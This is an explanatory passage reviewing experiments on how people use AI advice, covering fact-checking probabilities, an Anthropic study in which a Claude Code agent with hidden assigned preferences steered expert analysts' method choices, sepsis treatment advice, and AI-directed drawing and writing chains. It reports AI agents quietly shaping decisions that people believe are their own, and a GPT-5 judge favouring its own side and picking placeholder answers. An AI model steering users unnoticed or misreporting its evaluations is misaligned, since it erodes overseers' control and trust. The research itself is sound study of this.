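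The researchers measured how often people classified statements correctly after seeing each probability *x* from the AI. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. People did worse than that when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, so they would have been right more often by copying it. In a later test, people who saw a probability of 81% were right 78% of the time. When the AI was unsure, people improved on it. At a probability of 50%, following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, but people got 62% right.

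Participants underused the AI's predictions mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. To separate overconfidence from distrust of the AI, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave each source of evidence. The ideal weight is 1 for each of two independent sources, but people gave the AI's prediction about 0.8 and their own evidence about 1.6.

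Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, a person's own search gives odds of 2 to 1 that a statement is false, and the AI's prediction gives odds of 3 to 1 that it is true. The correct combined odds are 3 to 2 that it is true. With a weight of 0.8 on the AI's prediction and 1.6 on the person's own evidence, the odds of "true" become 3^0.8 / 2^1.6, or about 0.8 to 1, so the person wrongly answers "false". The researchers estimate that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. They did not preregister this part of the analysis.

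People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. This is partly sensible because a confident, well-calibrated AI leaves less to find out, and the reduced effort was estimated to make people's own evidence only slightly worse. But people who search less should also give more weight to the AI, and participants who hadn't used outside sources were especially overconfident.

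Professionals can underuse an AI for a different reason. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence, although the two overlapped. On the same scale as before, an earlier estimate put their weight on the AI at 0.26 and on their own evidence at 0.87. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could reduce the overlap by training AI tools to focus on information people aren't already using.

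### Giving people only the uncertain cases

If people do worse than the AI when it is confident and better when it is unsure, it makes sense to divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues propose letting the AI decide statements to which it assigns a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, and giving people the rest along with the AI's estimate. They used *V*(*x*) to predict how well this policy and four alternatives would perform, then tested all five on new participants. The first-stage predictions were within 1.6 points of the results.

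| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three broad probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | (no people involved) | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the share of true statements among their cases | 74.7% |
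| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

The AI's advice clearly helped people who had to judge every statement, but they still scored slightly below the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than either approach. Once people judged only the uncertain statements, showing them the AI's probability added 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the benefit came from assigning each statement to whichever was better at judging it, rather than from people and the AI working on the same one.

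In an August 2026 revision, the team projected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, with web access. Sol alone would get 86.4% of cases right, while people who saw its probability and made every decision themselves would get 83.0%. If Sol and people divided the cases, with people deciding 13.9% of them, accuracy would be 86.7%. The projection assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same figure from GPT-4o in 2024. Of 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

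Under the policy, nobody reviews the AI's confident decisions, so its confident mistakes go uncaught, but reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed. The policy also requires a reliable estimate of the probability that each decision is correct. Researchers could calculate this for Wikipedia statements because they had thousands with known answers. The agent at the employment office has no comparable record for its choice of evaluation method, so the office would have no sound basis for deciding which of the agent's plans to approve without review.

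### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they define mistakes differently. Shaw and Nave report separately on the problems where the AI was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues average over all statements with the same probability, including those where the AI leaned the wrong way. The same person can follow too many wrong predictions and reject too many right ones, so both findings can be true.

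The form of the advice probably matters too. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave a fluent explanation whether it was right or wrong, and nothing in the chat revealed that it was wrong half the time. The fact-checkers saw only a number, and when it was 50%, they knew they had to find out for themselves. UC Irvine (2025) reported that language models did not indicate their confidence by default, which could mislead users when the answers were wrong.

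*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a 2023 experiment, is partly comparable because people judged news headlines with the help of written fact-checks from a language model.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, participants who chose to read the fact-checks became more likely to believe false headlines, but not true ones. Because this group was self-selected, the text of the fact-checks may not have been the cause. Agarwal and colleagues used plain numbers to limit the influence of wording and left the effects of free-form conversation with an AI to later research.

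Whether people form a view first explains less of the difference. The fact-checkers saw the AI's probability before they looked anything up, and they still gave their own evidence too much weight. In the film experiments, people declined few questions when advice appeared automatically, and only slightly more when they could think before asking for it. A prior view may matter more in other settings. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, but an editor who begins with the AI's draft may have no earlier answer to stick to.

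The tasks also differed in how easily people could discover that the AI was wrong. In the reasoning problems, the wrong answer matched most people's first intuition, so they had little reason to doubt it, and they could only check it by solving the problem. In the fact-checking task, participants could click on a search link, and they reported using outside sources for 64% of statements. They then overrated the evidence they found. Checking the method in the employment report is much closer to solving the problem again, because the analyst would have to think of a comparison group, request the records of applicants who didn't get a place and rerun the evaluation.

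## How an AI's choices inside an analysis become the expert's own

Most of the questions in those experiments had a right answer, so researchers could count the mistakes, but many choices inside an analysis have no single right answer. For instance, the employment-office analyst could have measured success by wages instead of employment, and either choice would have been defensible.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic on 27 October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested who makes such choices when an expert works with an AI agent. Fifty analysts experienced in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. For each choice of method, a coin toss decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts ended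 up with the agent's option 86% of the time.

### Four choices and a threshold

Each session lasted about an hour and used Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser-based code editor, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The analysts had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data. They could measure productivity as either crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost, and compare farms using either levels adjustment or difference-in-differences, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026).

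The choice between those two methods can decide whether a programme is judged a success. In an invented example, yields rose by 9% on the farms that took the advice and by 4% on the others. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an estimated effect of about 5%. Levels adjustment compares yields after the programme on farms that are alike in size, soil and so on. If the advised farms started 3% behind similar farms, they are now about 2% ahead, so the estimate is 2%. The first method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the advice, and the second assumes that similar farms would have ended up with equal yields. Either assumption can be reasonable, but the cooperative had set a threshold of a 3–4% gain in productivity, so the programme in this example would pass by the first method and fail by the second.

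A fifth coin toss decided which final recommendation the agent would favour. The agent received its preferences through a system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't see. It had to make the best honest case for its side without distorting the data, and it had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know it had been assigned a side.

### How often the analysts followed

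Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the follow rate for each choice. The last column converts each rate *f* into influence (2*f* − 1).

| Choice | Ended with the agent's option | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 0.84 |
| Weighting of the data | 90% | 0.80 |
| Comparison method | 82% | 0.64 |
| Farms covered | 81% | 0.62 |

Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that, averaged over the four choices, the agent's support made an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option, which is what a follow rate of 86% implies. Analysts may have held firmer views about comparison methods, which are their speciality, than about how to measure a farm's productivity. But the differences between the rows are small, since ten points is only five analysts out of 50.

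If the four choices were independent of each other, about 55% of the analysts would have ended up with the agent's option on all of them (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81). Some people probably defer more than others, which would make the true share higher.

Some analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that these analysts switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% is a rough measure of how often people change their minds anyway. The 54-point gap between the two rates is smaller than the 72-point gap for all the choices together. Having a view beforehand seems to have given some protection, although people who volunteer a view probably also know more about the question or care more about it.

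One remedy the researchers propose is to ask for the expert's opinion before the agent makes a recommendation. The 60% figure suggests that this alone would not be enough. But a view mentioned in conversation is easier to drop than one an analyst has written down with reasons, and the experiment didn't compare the two.

### How the agent's methods carried through to the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Among analysts whose agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% of those whose agent favoured the opposite. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference is four or five people.

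Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate this effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent's preference had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that the p-value was 0.037 before the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics, and that both tests were one-tailed, so they checked only for an effect in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above 0.05. The evidence that the agent could sway the recommendation directly is therefore weak.

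The researchers' explanation is that by this stage the analysts had a number and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for argument. But the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the number. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agents' randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations on whether to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is imprecise because the analysis covers at most 50 recommendations.

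This weakens a common safeguard in organisations, which is to let the agent do the analysis and leave the final decision to a person. The director of the employment office makes the final decision, but if she funds any course that raises employment by 10 points or more, an agent that reports a 20-point rise has in effect made that decision for her.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent's preference led people to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate, such as ending a programme that had cleared the threshold. This mismatch is the closest thing to a plain mistake that the experiment could record. The estimated effect was 23 percentage points, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

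### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. In the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

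The 15% is weaker evidence than it looks that analysts didn't know where their choices came from. If someone asks a statistician why she used difference-in-differences, she will normally give a statistical reason and leave out who suggested it. An analyst who found the agent's argument convincing could reasonably repeat it, and may have known that it came from the agent.

Obozrevatel reports that the agent had about as much influence on people who called the recommendation their own as on those who said the agent had led. According to Mediafax, people who followed the agent closely were about as confident as those who followed it less. A manager who asked the analysts whether they had reached their own conclusions, or how sure they were, would therefore have learned little about how much the agent had shaped the work.

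Researchers saw something similar long before AI agents existed, in an experiment on anchoring, which is the tendency for a first number to influence a final answer. They gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices. The professionals had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking prices swayed their estimates as much as the students', The Transmitter reports. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the professionals denied it and credited the property's features or their own judgement.

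Counts of who made each planning decision, like Anthropic's for Claude Code sessions, would not capture this influence either. An analyst who approved difference-in-differences would be counted as having chosen it, although the coin toss shows that, in most cases, she would have approved the other method if the agent had argued for that instead.

### Whether following the agent did any harm

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument is not in itself a loss of intellectual autonomy. Herdağdelen and colleagues write that participants may have been persuaded or may have just gone along. The distinction matters for judging the analysts, since a person who weighs an argument and accepts it has done her job. It matters less to the cooperative, whose programme would continue or end depending on which argument its analyst happened to hear.

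The agent argued for only one side. Experts often form their view as they work through an analysis, so the first good argument they hear may be the only one they consider. The researchers suggest that agents present the case for both options, which would at least let people compare them.

The experiment can't show that any decision got worse. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that overreliance and underreliance are meaningful only when there is a right answer, and they chose pairs of options where an expert could defend either one. The experiment also can't show whether analysts would have followed a clearly worse method as readily, partly because the agent had to give way when the data contradicted it.

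It is also uncertain how far the 86% applies to ordinary work. The researchers deliberately made the agent's preferences stronger than usual so that they could measure the effect. Everyday influence may be weaker, depending on the expert's own views, how clearly the task is defined and how the model behaves. It could also be stronger when the AI doesn't point out that there is a choice. The agents in the experiment argued openly for their options, so the analysts knew there was a choice, but nothing alerted the employment-office analyst to one.

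The study covered one task, one profession and one model. Its participants were all willing to work with an agent, and analysts who distrust AI might have resisted more. KIberblick notes that the researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which makes the plan a somewhat weaker guard against choosing tests to fit the data. Anthropic was also studying its own product. The main finding does not promote the product, and the effect on the choice of methods is far too large for late registration to explain, but the evidence would be more convincing if outsiders ran the same experiment on other companies' agents.

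One result of the experiment does favor the agent. Another 11 analysts chose to work without one. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used an agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. If the agent caused the difference in errors, its help with avoiding them might matter far more than its influence over choices that were defensible either way. But the 11 selected themselves and had less experience on average. Less experienced analysts would be expected to work more slowly and make more errors with or without an agent. Only random assignment to work with or without AI could separate the two explanations, and a group of 11 would be small even then.

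### Preferences that nobody chose

Outside an experiment, an agent's preferences come from its training and from details of the situation, and the people using it usually haven't examined those preferences. *Three Tips We Learnt from Benchmarking Claude as a Quant Analyst*, Caldwell's account of tests at Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that agents may pick a statistical approach because of the programming language or the available software libraries instead of the research question. An analyst working in Python and a colleague working in R could therefore get different methods without knowing that the language was the reason.

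In a test with 150 Claude Code agents, different models also consistently preferred different methods. An office that switches to a newer model may therefore change its methods without anyone deciding to. In other tests, agents' analyses or verdicts shifted when they were given a prior belief about the answer, so an analyst who mentions what she hopes to find may get an analysis that leans that way.

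These differences matter because reasonable methods can give very different answers. In research on drug side effects, the same drug can appear to raise or lower the risk of the same outcome, depending on the study design and the database.

When several teams study a question separately, disagreement between them is a warning that the answer depends on the method. Shared AI preferences could remove that warning. Suppose ten teams evaluate the same programme and each has to choose between two equally defensible methods. If each picks at random, the chance that all ten pick the same one is about 0.2%. If all ten use an agent with the same preference and follow it 86% of the time, the chance rises to about 22%, and on average between eight and nine of the ten will agree. A reader would take that agreement for independent confirmation. The 86% is the follow rate for an agent with deliberately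 strengthened preferences, so the calculation probably overstates the effect of a milder one. With a follow rate of 70%, the chance that all ten agree would be only about 3%, although on average seven of them would still share a method.

Mediafax reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues raise this concern for science, public policy and evaluations of AI safety. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the paper also warns that an agent's preferences may be arbitrary or may diverge from people's interests. For example, measuring productivity as yield per hectare favours advice that gets more out of the land, while measuring it as yield per unit of cost favours advice that saves farmers money. A cooperative short of land should use the first measure and one short of cash should use the second, so an agent that always prefers one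 measure will suit only one of them.

Anthropic expressed a similar worry in its report on an early 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, writing that AI's distinctive analytical choices could affect our collective understanding of the economy and society. The survey was the first stage of a longer study that includes an experiment giving randomly selected researchers access to Claude Code.

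### Doctors who adapted the advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Critical care physicians decided how much fluid to give a patient and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment for each case beforehand, which provided a standard for judging the decisions that the farm experiment lacked.

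The AI, which was not a language model, looked for similar patients in hospital records, used them to estimate the risk of death under each of 12 treatment plans and recommended the plan with the lowest risk. The researchers first tested it on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations scored better than the original clinicians' treatments on a measure that combined patients' final outcomes with changes in the severity of their illness. Its advantage was significantly smaller in complex cases, both when the viable treatments varied widely and when patients had many abnormal clinical signs. In those cases it may even have done worse than the clinicians, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

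In the experiment, 228 American physicians each made decisions on up to six complex written cases. They worked on one case without AI and saw advice on the rest, in one of three forms chosen at random.

| What the physicians saw | Optimal choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
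| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice made physicians' decisions significantly better or worse than no advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation made optimal choices about 9 percentage points more often than unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The single recommendation did produce significantly better decisions than advice showing options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues say that physicians who saw the single recommendation overcame poor advice, because they scored about 24 points above the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. But ignoring the advice completely would have produced a score of about 47%, which accounts for about 15 of those points, so unaided decisions are the better comparison.

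Physicians chose the treatment the AI would recommend in 8.0% of decisions without AI and 26.8% with it. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which suggests some overreliance. Physicians who departed from a poor recommendation often moved only one step away from it, for example by keeping the fluids and changing the dose of vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose such neighbouring treatments in 25.5% of decisions without AI and 38.8% with it, though this difference could be chance. When the recommendation was good, they chose neighbouring treatments less often with AI (21.3%) than without it (48.7%).

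The researchers suggest that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. One participant reported spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said that the AI had made them think harder, so this explanation is plausible but has little direct support. Neighbouring treatments may have been optimal much more often than distant ones simply because the good treatments in these cases were close to the AI's poor ones. With a different set of cases, staying close to the AI's recommendation could have kept physicians near a bad plan. The physicians also worked from written descriptions, spending a median of under two minutes on each, and their decisions were judged by the panel's ratings rather than by outcomes in real patients.

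Even so, the sepsis experiment shows that counting how often people adopt an AI's choice can miss part of its influence. Physicians chose something other than the system's recommendation almost three-quarters of the time, but the system also affected which other treatment they chose. This kind of partial influence could hardly appear in the farm experiment, because each choice had only two options. An editor has far more options, and may change an agent's plan in several places while staying close to the original.

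The researchers had expected the two less prescriptive forms of advice to leave physicians freer to reason for themselves. Instead, physicians given a list of options to consider chose one of the listed treatments 38.5% of the time, up from 15.6% without AI, whether the list was good or poor. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". When the AI wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose them in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without the warning. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose presenting arguments for both sides, which differs from listing treatments, but the sepsis results are a reason to test their proposal before relying on it.

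## What changes when the AI gives the direction and people select

The analysts in the farm experiment made each choice of method once. Much AI-led work instead goes through several rounds, in which an instructor asks for changes and a selector decides which version goes forward. A manager who lets an AI give the instructions but does the selecting herself may feel that she is still in charge, since nothing goes forward without her approval.

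A series of 20 experiments, most of them run between November 2025 and February 2026, tested how much that approval is worth. The task was a form of vibe coding, in which a person describes what they want in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. The experiments involved 737 people, 120 of whom only rated the results.

### Copying animals in code

Each trial was a chain of 15 rounds aimed at reproducing a picture of an animal as an SVG, an image format that describes shapes and colours in text. In round 1, the instructor described the picture and OpenAI's GPT-5 turned the description into code. In round 2, the instructor compared the result with the original and said what to improve. From round 3, a selector first chose whichever of two versions looked more like the original, and the instructor then wrote the next request for that version. GPT-5 wrote the code in every condition, so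 its drawing ability could not explain the differences between conditions.

In the human-led chains, one person did both jobs in each round, and a chain's rounds were split among different people. In the AI-led chains, GPT-5 did both jobs, and each turn was a new request. In both cases, each turn was based mainly on the original and the current version, without a full record of earlier attempts.

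The 120 raters scored how closely each copy resembled its original, from 1 (completely dissimilar) to 7 (identical). Human-led and AI-led chains scored the same in round 1. The human-led copies then improved while the AI-led ones did not, and by the end the gap between the two groups was 1.01 points.

| Who instructs | Who selects | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | about 2.7 |
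| People | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | about 1.7 |
| People in 75% of rounds, GPT-5 in the rest | Same as instructor | 2.23 |
| People in 50% of rounds, GPT-5 in the rest | Same as instructor | 2.02 |
| People in 25% of rounds, GPT-5 in the rest | Same as instructor | 1.85 |

(The two approximate scores follow from the differences the researchers reported between conditions.)

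All of these scores are low. On the raters' scale, 2 means "mostly dissimilar" and 3 means "slightly similar", and even the best arrangement averaged below 3. The experiments show who made progress on a task that was hard for GPT-5 to carry out, and the results may not apply to tasks where the first version is already good.

### Why a human selector could not make up for an AI instructor

The first four rows of the table show how much instructing and selecting each contributed. Replacing the AI instructor with people raised the final score by about 1.2 points when GPT-5 selected and by about 0.4 when people selected. Replacing the AI selector with people raised the score by about 0.6 points when GPT-5 gave the instructions. When people gave the instructions, chains with an AI selector scored slightly higher than those with human selectors, though that difference could be due to chance.

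Human selection therefore helped most where the instructions were poor, but it recovered only a little over half of the loss caused by the AI's instructions. A selector can reject a bad change but can't ask for a better one, and the same AI directs the next proposal.

People accepted 66% of new versions when other people had given the instructions, but only 34% when GPT-5 had. GPT-5 accepted a similar share, 38%, of the versions that people had directed. In both arrangements that split the roles between people and GPT-5, selectors therefore accepted about four or five changes per chain over the 13 rounds that included a selection. Of these two arrangements, the chains with human instructions finished 0.6 points higher, so their accepted changes must have been better, or their rejected ones less harmful.

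The mixed chains suggest that a few rounds of AI direction can do lasting damage. If every AI round did the same harm, letting GPT-5 direct a quarter of the rounds should have lowered scores by a quarter of the gap between all-human and all-AI chains, or about 0.25 points, but the drop was nearly 0.5. The researchers conclude that even limited AI guidance could push a chain in a direction that later human instructions did not fully correct. A person who takes over in round 9 starts with a drawing shaped by eight rounds of decisions and can make only one request per round to undo them.

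These figures are less certain than their p-values imply. The condition with an AI instructor and a human selector had only ten chains, one for each animal. The statistical tests also treated images from the same chain as independent, although each image was built from an earlier one. One unlucky early image could have lowered the scores of many later ones.

### What the controls ruled out

People tended to write short requests that named something to change, whereas GPT-5 wrote long, detailed descriptions. A request such as "make the ears more pointed" (an invented example) identifies what is wrong with the current drawing. If the coding model instead gets a paragraph describing an ideal cat, it has to work out which parts of the drawing already match.

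The gap remained when the researchers repeated the AI-led condition with instructions limited to 10, 20 or 30 words, so length was not the main problem. They attribute the gap to a difference in strategy, because even a short description of the goal leaves out which error to fix first.

GPT-5 also had a handicap in the main experiment because it saw the original animal as a picture but the copies only as code. In one control, the researchers showed it the rendered copies instead, and in another they showed it both the rendered copies and the code. Neither version improved over the rounds, and both finished well below the human-led chains, so the researchers rule out limited access to the image as the cause of the weaker results.

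Their figures support a weaker conclusion. With the image alone, the AI-led chains finished 0.59 points below the human-led ones, compared with 1.01 in the main experiment. The handicap may account for part of the gap, but not for the lack of progress. With both image and code, the AI-led chains got worse from round to round and finished 1.25 points below the human-led ones. Each control had only ten chains, and it isn't clear why the extra information hurt.

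Another control used a method called Feedback Descent, in which the selector explains its choice and suggests improvements, following a detailed marking guide that GPT-5 had written for each animal. These chains finished 0.88 points below the human-led ones and also did not improve. But this may not have been a fair test, because in both examples of the selector's feedback in the appendix, GPT-5 reported that neither drawing had displayed and that it had picked the first option as a placeholder. The paper does not report how often this happened. In the main experiment, the AI selector could answer only with a number, so a similar failure would not have been visible in its answers. Such failures would not explain why GPT-5's instructions led to worse drawings when people did the selecting.

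The choice of model mattered more than the researchers' summary implies. They repeated the AI-led condition with two other models as instructor and selector, keeping GPT-5 as the coder. Gemini 3 Pro finished at 1.81 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.25, and like GPT-5, neither improved over the rounds. But Claude finished 0.45 points below the human-led chains, less than half of GPT-5's gap. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude as instructor and selector therefore helped about as much as keeping GPT-5 as instructor and having people select.

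All of these models date from late 2025, and the researchers expect improved models to narrow the difference. A model trained to draw in SVG might remove it. The researchers have published their data and materials, so other teams can run the same chains with newer models. Until someone does, the 1.01-point difference is best read as a result for GPT-5 rather than a general effect of AI direction.

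### What an AI rater would have concluded

The researchers also asked GPT-5 to rate the copies from the human-led and AI-led chains, with three ratings for each image. Its scores did not separate the two groups. It was less sensitive than people to the difference in quality and tended to rate its own side's work more favourably. A team that had relied on these ratings alone would have concluded that it made no difference who gave the instructions. (AI judges have shown similar problems in other studies.)

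This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' practical advice that people should set the direction while AI supports evaluation and execution. The advice rests on the chains in which people instructed and GPT-5 selected, which scored 2.88. If GPT-5 could barely tell a good chain from a bad one, it is unlikely to have been an expert selector.

GPT-5 may have been better at comparing two versions of the same drawing than at scoring one image on its own. Alternatively, selection may have mattered little in those chains because most human instructions led to usable drawings, whichever version went forward. If so, an organisation could safely hand selection to an AI only as long as the instructions remained good. The AI would be least useful when the instructions were bad, which is when people's selecting did help.

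### Students who could only confirm the AI's stories

In a drawing task, the instructor has something to copy. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, tested a similar division of work on a task with nothing to copy. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next, and randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements for the second story.

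In the "human confirmation" arrangement, ChatGPT produced the idea, outline, draft and edits. Students wrote the prompts but could not include their own ideas, and could only accept each output or ask for another. In the "human creativity" arrangement, students came up with the idea and outline without AI. ChatGPT then wrote and edited the story, and students could again only accept each output or ask for another. In the "copilot" arrangement, students and ChatGPT could both contribute at every stage.

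Four raters, two of them fellow students, scored each story from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written it or how. Stories from the confirmation group scored 0.34 points lower than those from the human creativity group and 0.32 lower than those from the copilot group. The groups had written equally good stories without AI.

The comparison between the confirmation and human creativity groups is especially useful because only the source of the idea and outline differed. Both groups left the prose to ChatGPT and had the same limited power over it. Changing the source was enough to lower the quality modestly, by about a quarter of the standard deviation of the raters' scores, mainly because the stories were less interesting and less coherent. Originality did not differ much.

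In the confirmation group, how well students had written on their own made no significant difference to the quality of their stories with ChatGPT. In the other two groups, the better writers still tended to write better stories. Weaker writers did not gain more from confirmation than from the other arrangements, so the range narrowed because the good writers did worse. Students finished about 36% faster with ChatGPT than without it, though some of that may be due to practice, and the three groups did not differ significantly in speed.

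AI direction also made the stories more alike. On a measure of how similar a group's stories were in meaning, the students' unaided stories scored 0.647. The score was 0.710 when students supplied the idea and outline, 0.743 in the copilot group and 0.779 in the confirmation group. Readers are more likely to notice such similarity in stories than in evaluations that share a statistical method.

Students in the confirmation group were less satisfied with the process than those in the other two groups, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story". Many of the farm analysts, by contrast, felt that the recommendation was their own. But they could argue with the agent and change anything, while these students were forbidden to contribute ideas. An explicit restriction probably makes it more obvious who is directing the work.

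ChatGPT 3.5 is a very old model, and Hosanagar and Ahn accept that newer ones may produce different results. They argue that the differences between arrangements should outlast improvements in the models. That is doubtful for quality, because the advantage of a human outline depends on people outlining better than the AI does. It is more plausible for similarity, because a better model can still steer its many users towards the same stories.

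### Advertisements that were better without people

An experiment with professional writers found no benefit from human direction. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023), ten content creators from a leading consulting firm wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer and campaign messages for causes such as recycling, each under 100 words.

The researchers compared four ways of producing the texts. A professional or ChatGPT-4 wrote alone, or one of them produced the final text after seeing what the other had written. Whoever went last could use the other's text as a draft to edit or only as inspiration. Online participants then rated how satisfied they would be with each text, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages from the participants who did not know that AI was involved:

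| How the text was produced | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 alone | 5.29 |
| Professional drafts, ChatGPT-4 finishes | 5.23 |
| ChatGPT-4 drafts, professional finishes | 4.95 |
| Professional alone | 4.93 |

Ratings depended on who produced the final text. In the second and third rows, texts did better when a person went first and the AI finished, which seems to agree with the drawing experiments if the first draft sets the direction. But ChatGPT-4 did at least as well with no professional draft, so there is no sign that the human contribution helped. Professionals who started from ChatGPT-4's draft ended up with texts that raters liked less than that draft. The gap between the two mixed arrangements was smaller for advertisements than for campaign messages, which Zhang and Gosline attribute to professionals keeping more of the AI's wording when the text was mostly product description.

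The result is weaker evidence against human direction than the table suggests. The researchers had already chosen the product, purpose, length and features to mention, which left little direction for either the person or the AI to set. There was also only one round, and the drawing chains showed no difference after one round either. The experiment measured what members of the public thought of a short text, not whether the advertisement sold anything. It had 1,203 raters but only ten texts for each arrangement, so a few weak texts could have changed an average considerably. Every professional also wrote the unaided text first, which makes the comparison with their assisted work harder to interpret.

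Still, this is a real exception. On a short, well-specified writing task, professionals who had final say over an AI's draft did not improve it in its audience's judgment. How well people edit single drafts in general is a separate question from who should direct work over many rounds.

### When direction matters more than selection

A simple model shows how the number of rounds matters. Suppose that each new version is either one step better or one step worse than the one before. Let *q* be the chance that the instruction makes it better, and *s* the chance that the selector picks the better of the two versions. The work moves forward when a better version is accepted and backward when a worse one is accepted, so

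expected progress per round = *qs* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) = *q* + *s* − 1

With instructions that help 70% of the time and a selector who picks at random, the work gains an average of 0.2 steps per round, or 2.6 steps over 13 rounds. With instructions that help only 30% of the time, it loses 2.6 steps over the same period. The difference in a single round is less than half a step, which would be easy to miss. A selector who is right 90% of the time turns the loss into a gain of 2.6 steps, but would gain 7.8 steps with the better instructions.

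In this model, a better selector improves the result by the same amount whether a person or an AI gives the instructions. The drawing experiments contradict this, because human selection improved the drawings when the AI gave the instructions but had no effect when people did. One possible reason is that good instructions soon brought the drawings to the limit of what GPT-5 could produce, after which selection could make little difference. The model also assumes that the better option is sometimes available, which may never be true in AI-led work.

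Suppose the employment-office analyst asks her agent for three evaluations of the training course and forwards the best one. If each has a 20% chance of using a proper comparison group, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If she can always recognise a sound evaluation, selecting more than doubles her chance of forwarding one. But agents tend to favour particular methods. If the same preference determines the method in all three evaluations, either all three will use a proper comparison group or all three will only compare employment before and after the course. Her chance then stays at 20%, and two sentences of instruction about the comparison group would help more than selecting.

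She would also select less well than the people in the drawing experiments. They had the original animal in front of them, so they could see when a new version had got worse, and they rejected two thirds of the versions that GPT-5 had directed. The farm analysts had no right answer to compare against and mostly went along with the agent, although both of their options were defensible. Selection is likely to protect people less when they can't see the goal, so the 0.6 points that human selectors added to the drawings are probably near the upper end of what to expect.

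The same doubt applies to human instructions. People may have directed the drawings well mainly because anyone can see that a giraffe's neck is too short. Choosing an evaluation method takes knowledge that the person may lack and the AI may have, in which case human direction could be worse than the AI's. The story experiment is some evidence that the finding extends beyond visible goals, since students' outlines helped even though they had no example to copy. However, the students were compared with ChatGPT 3.5, and the professionals who were compared with ChatGPT-4 added nothing.

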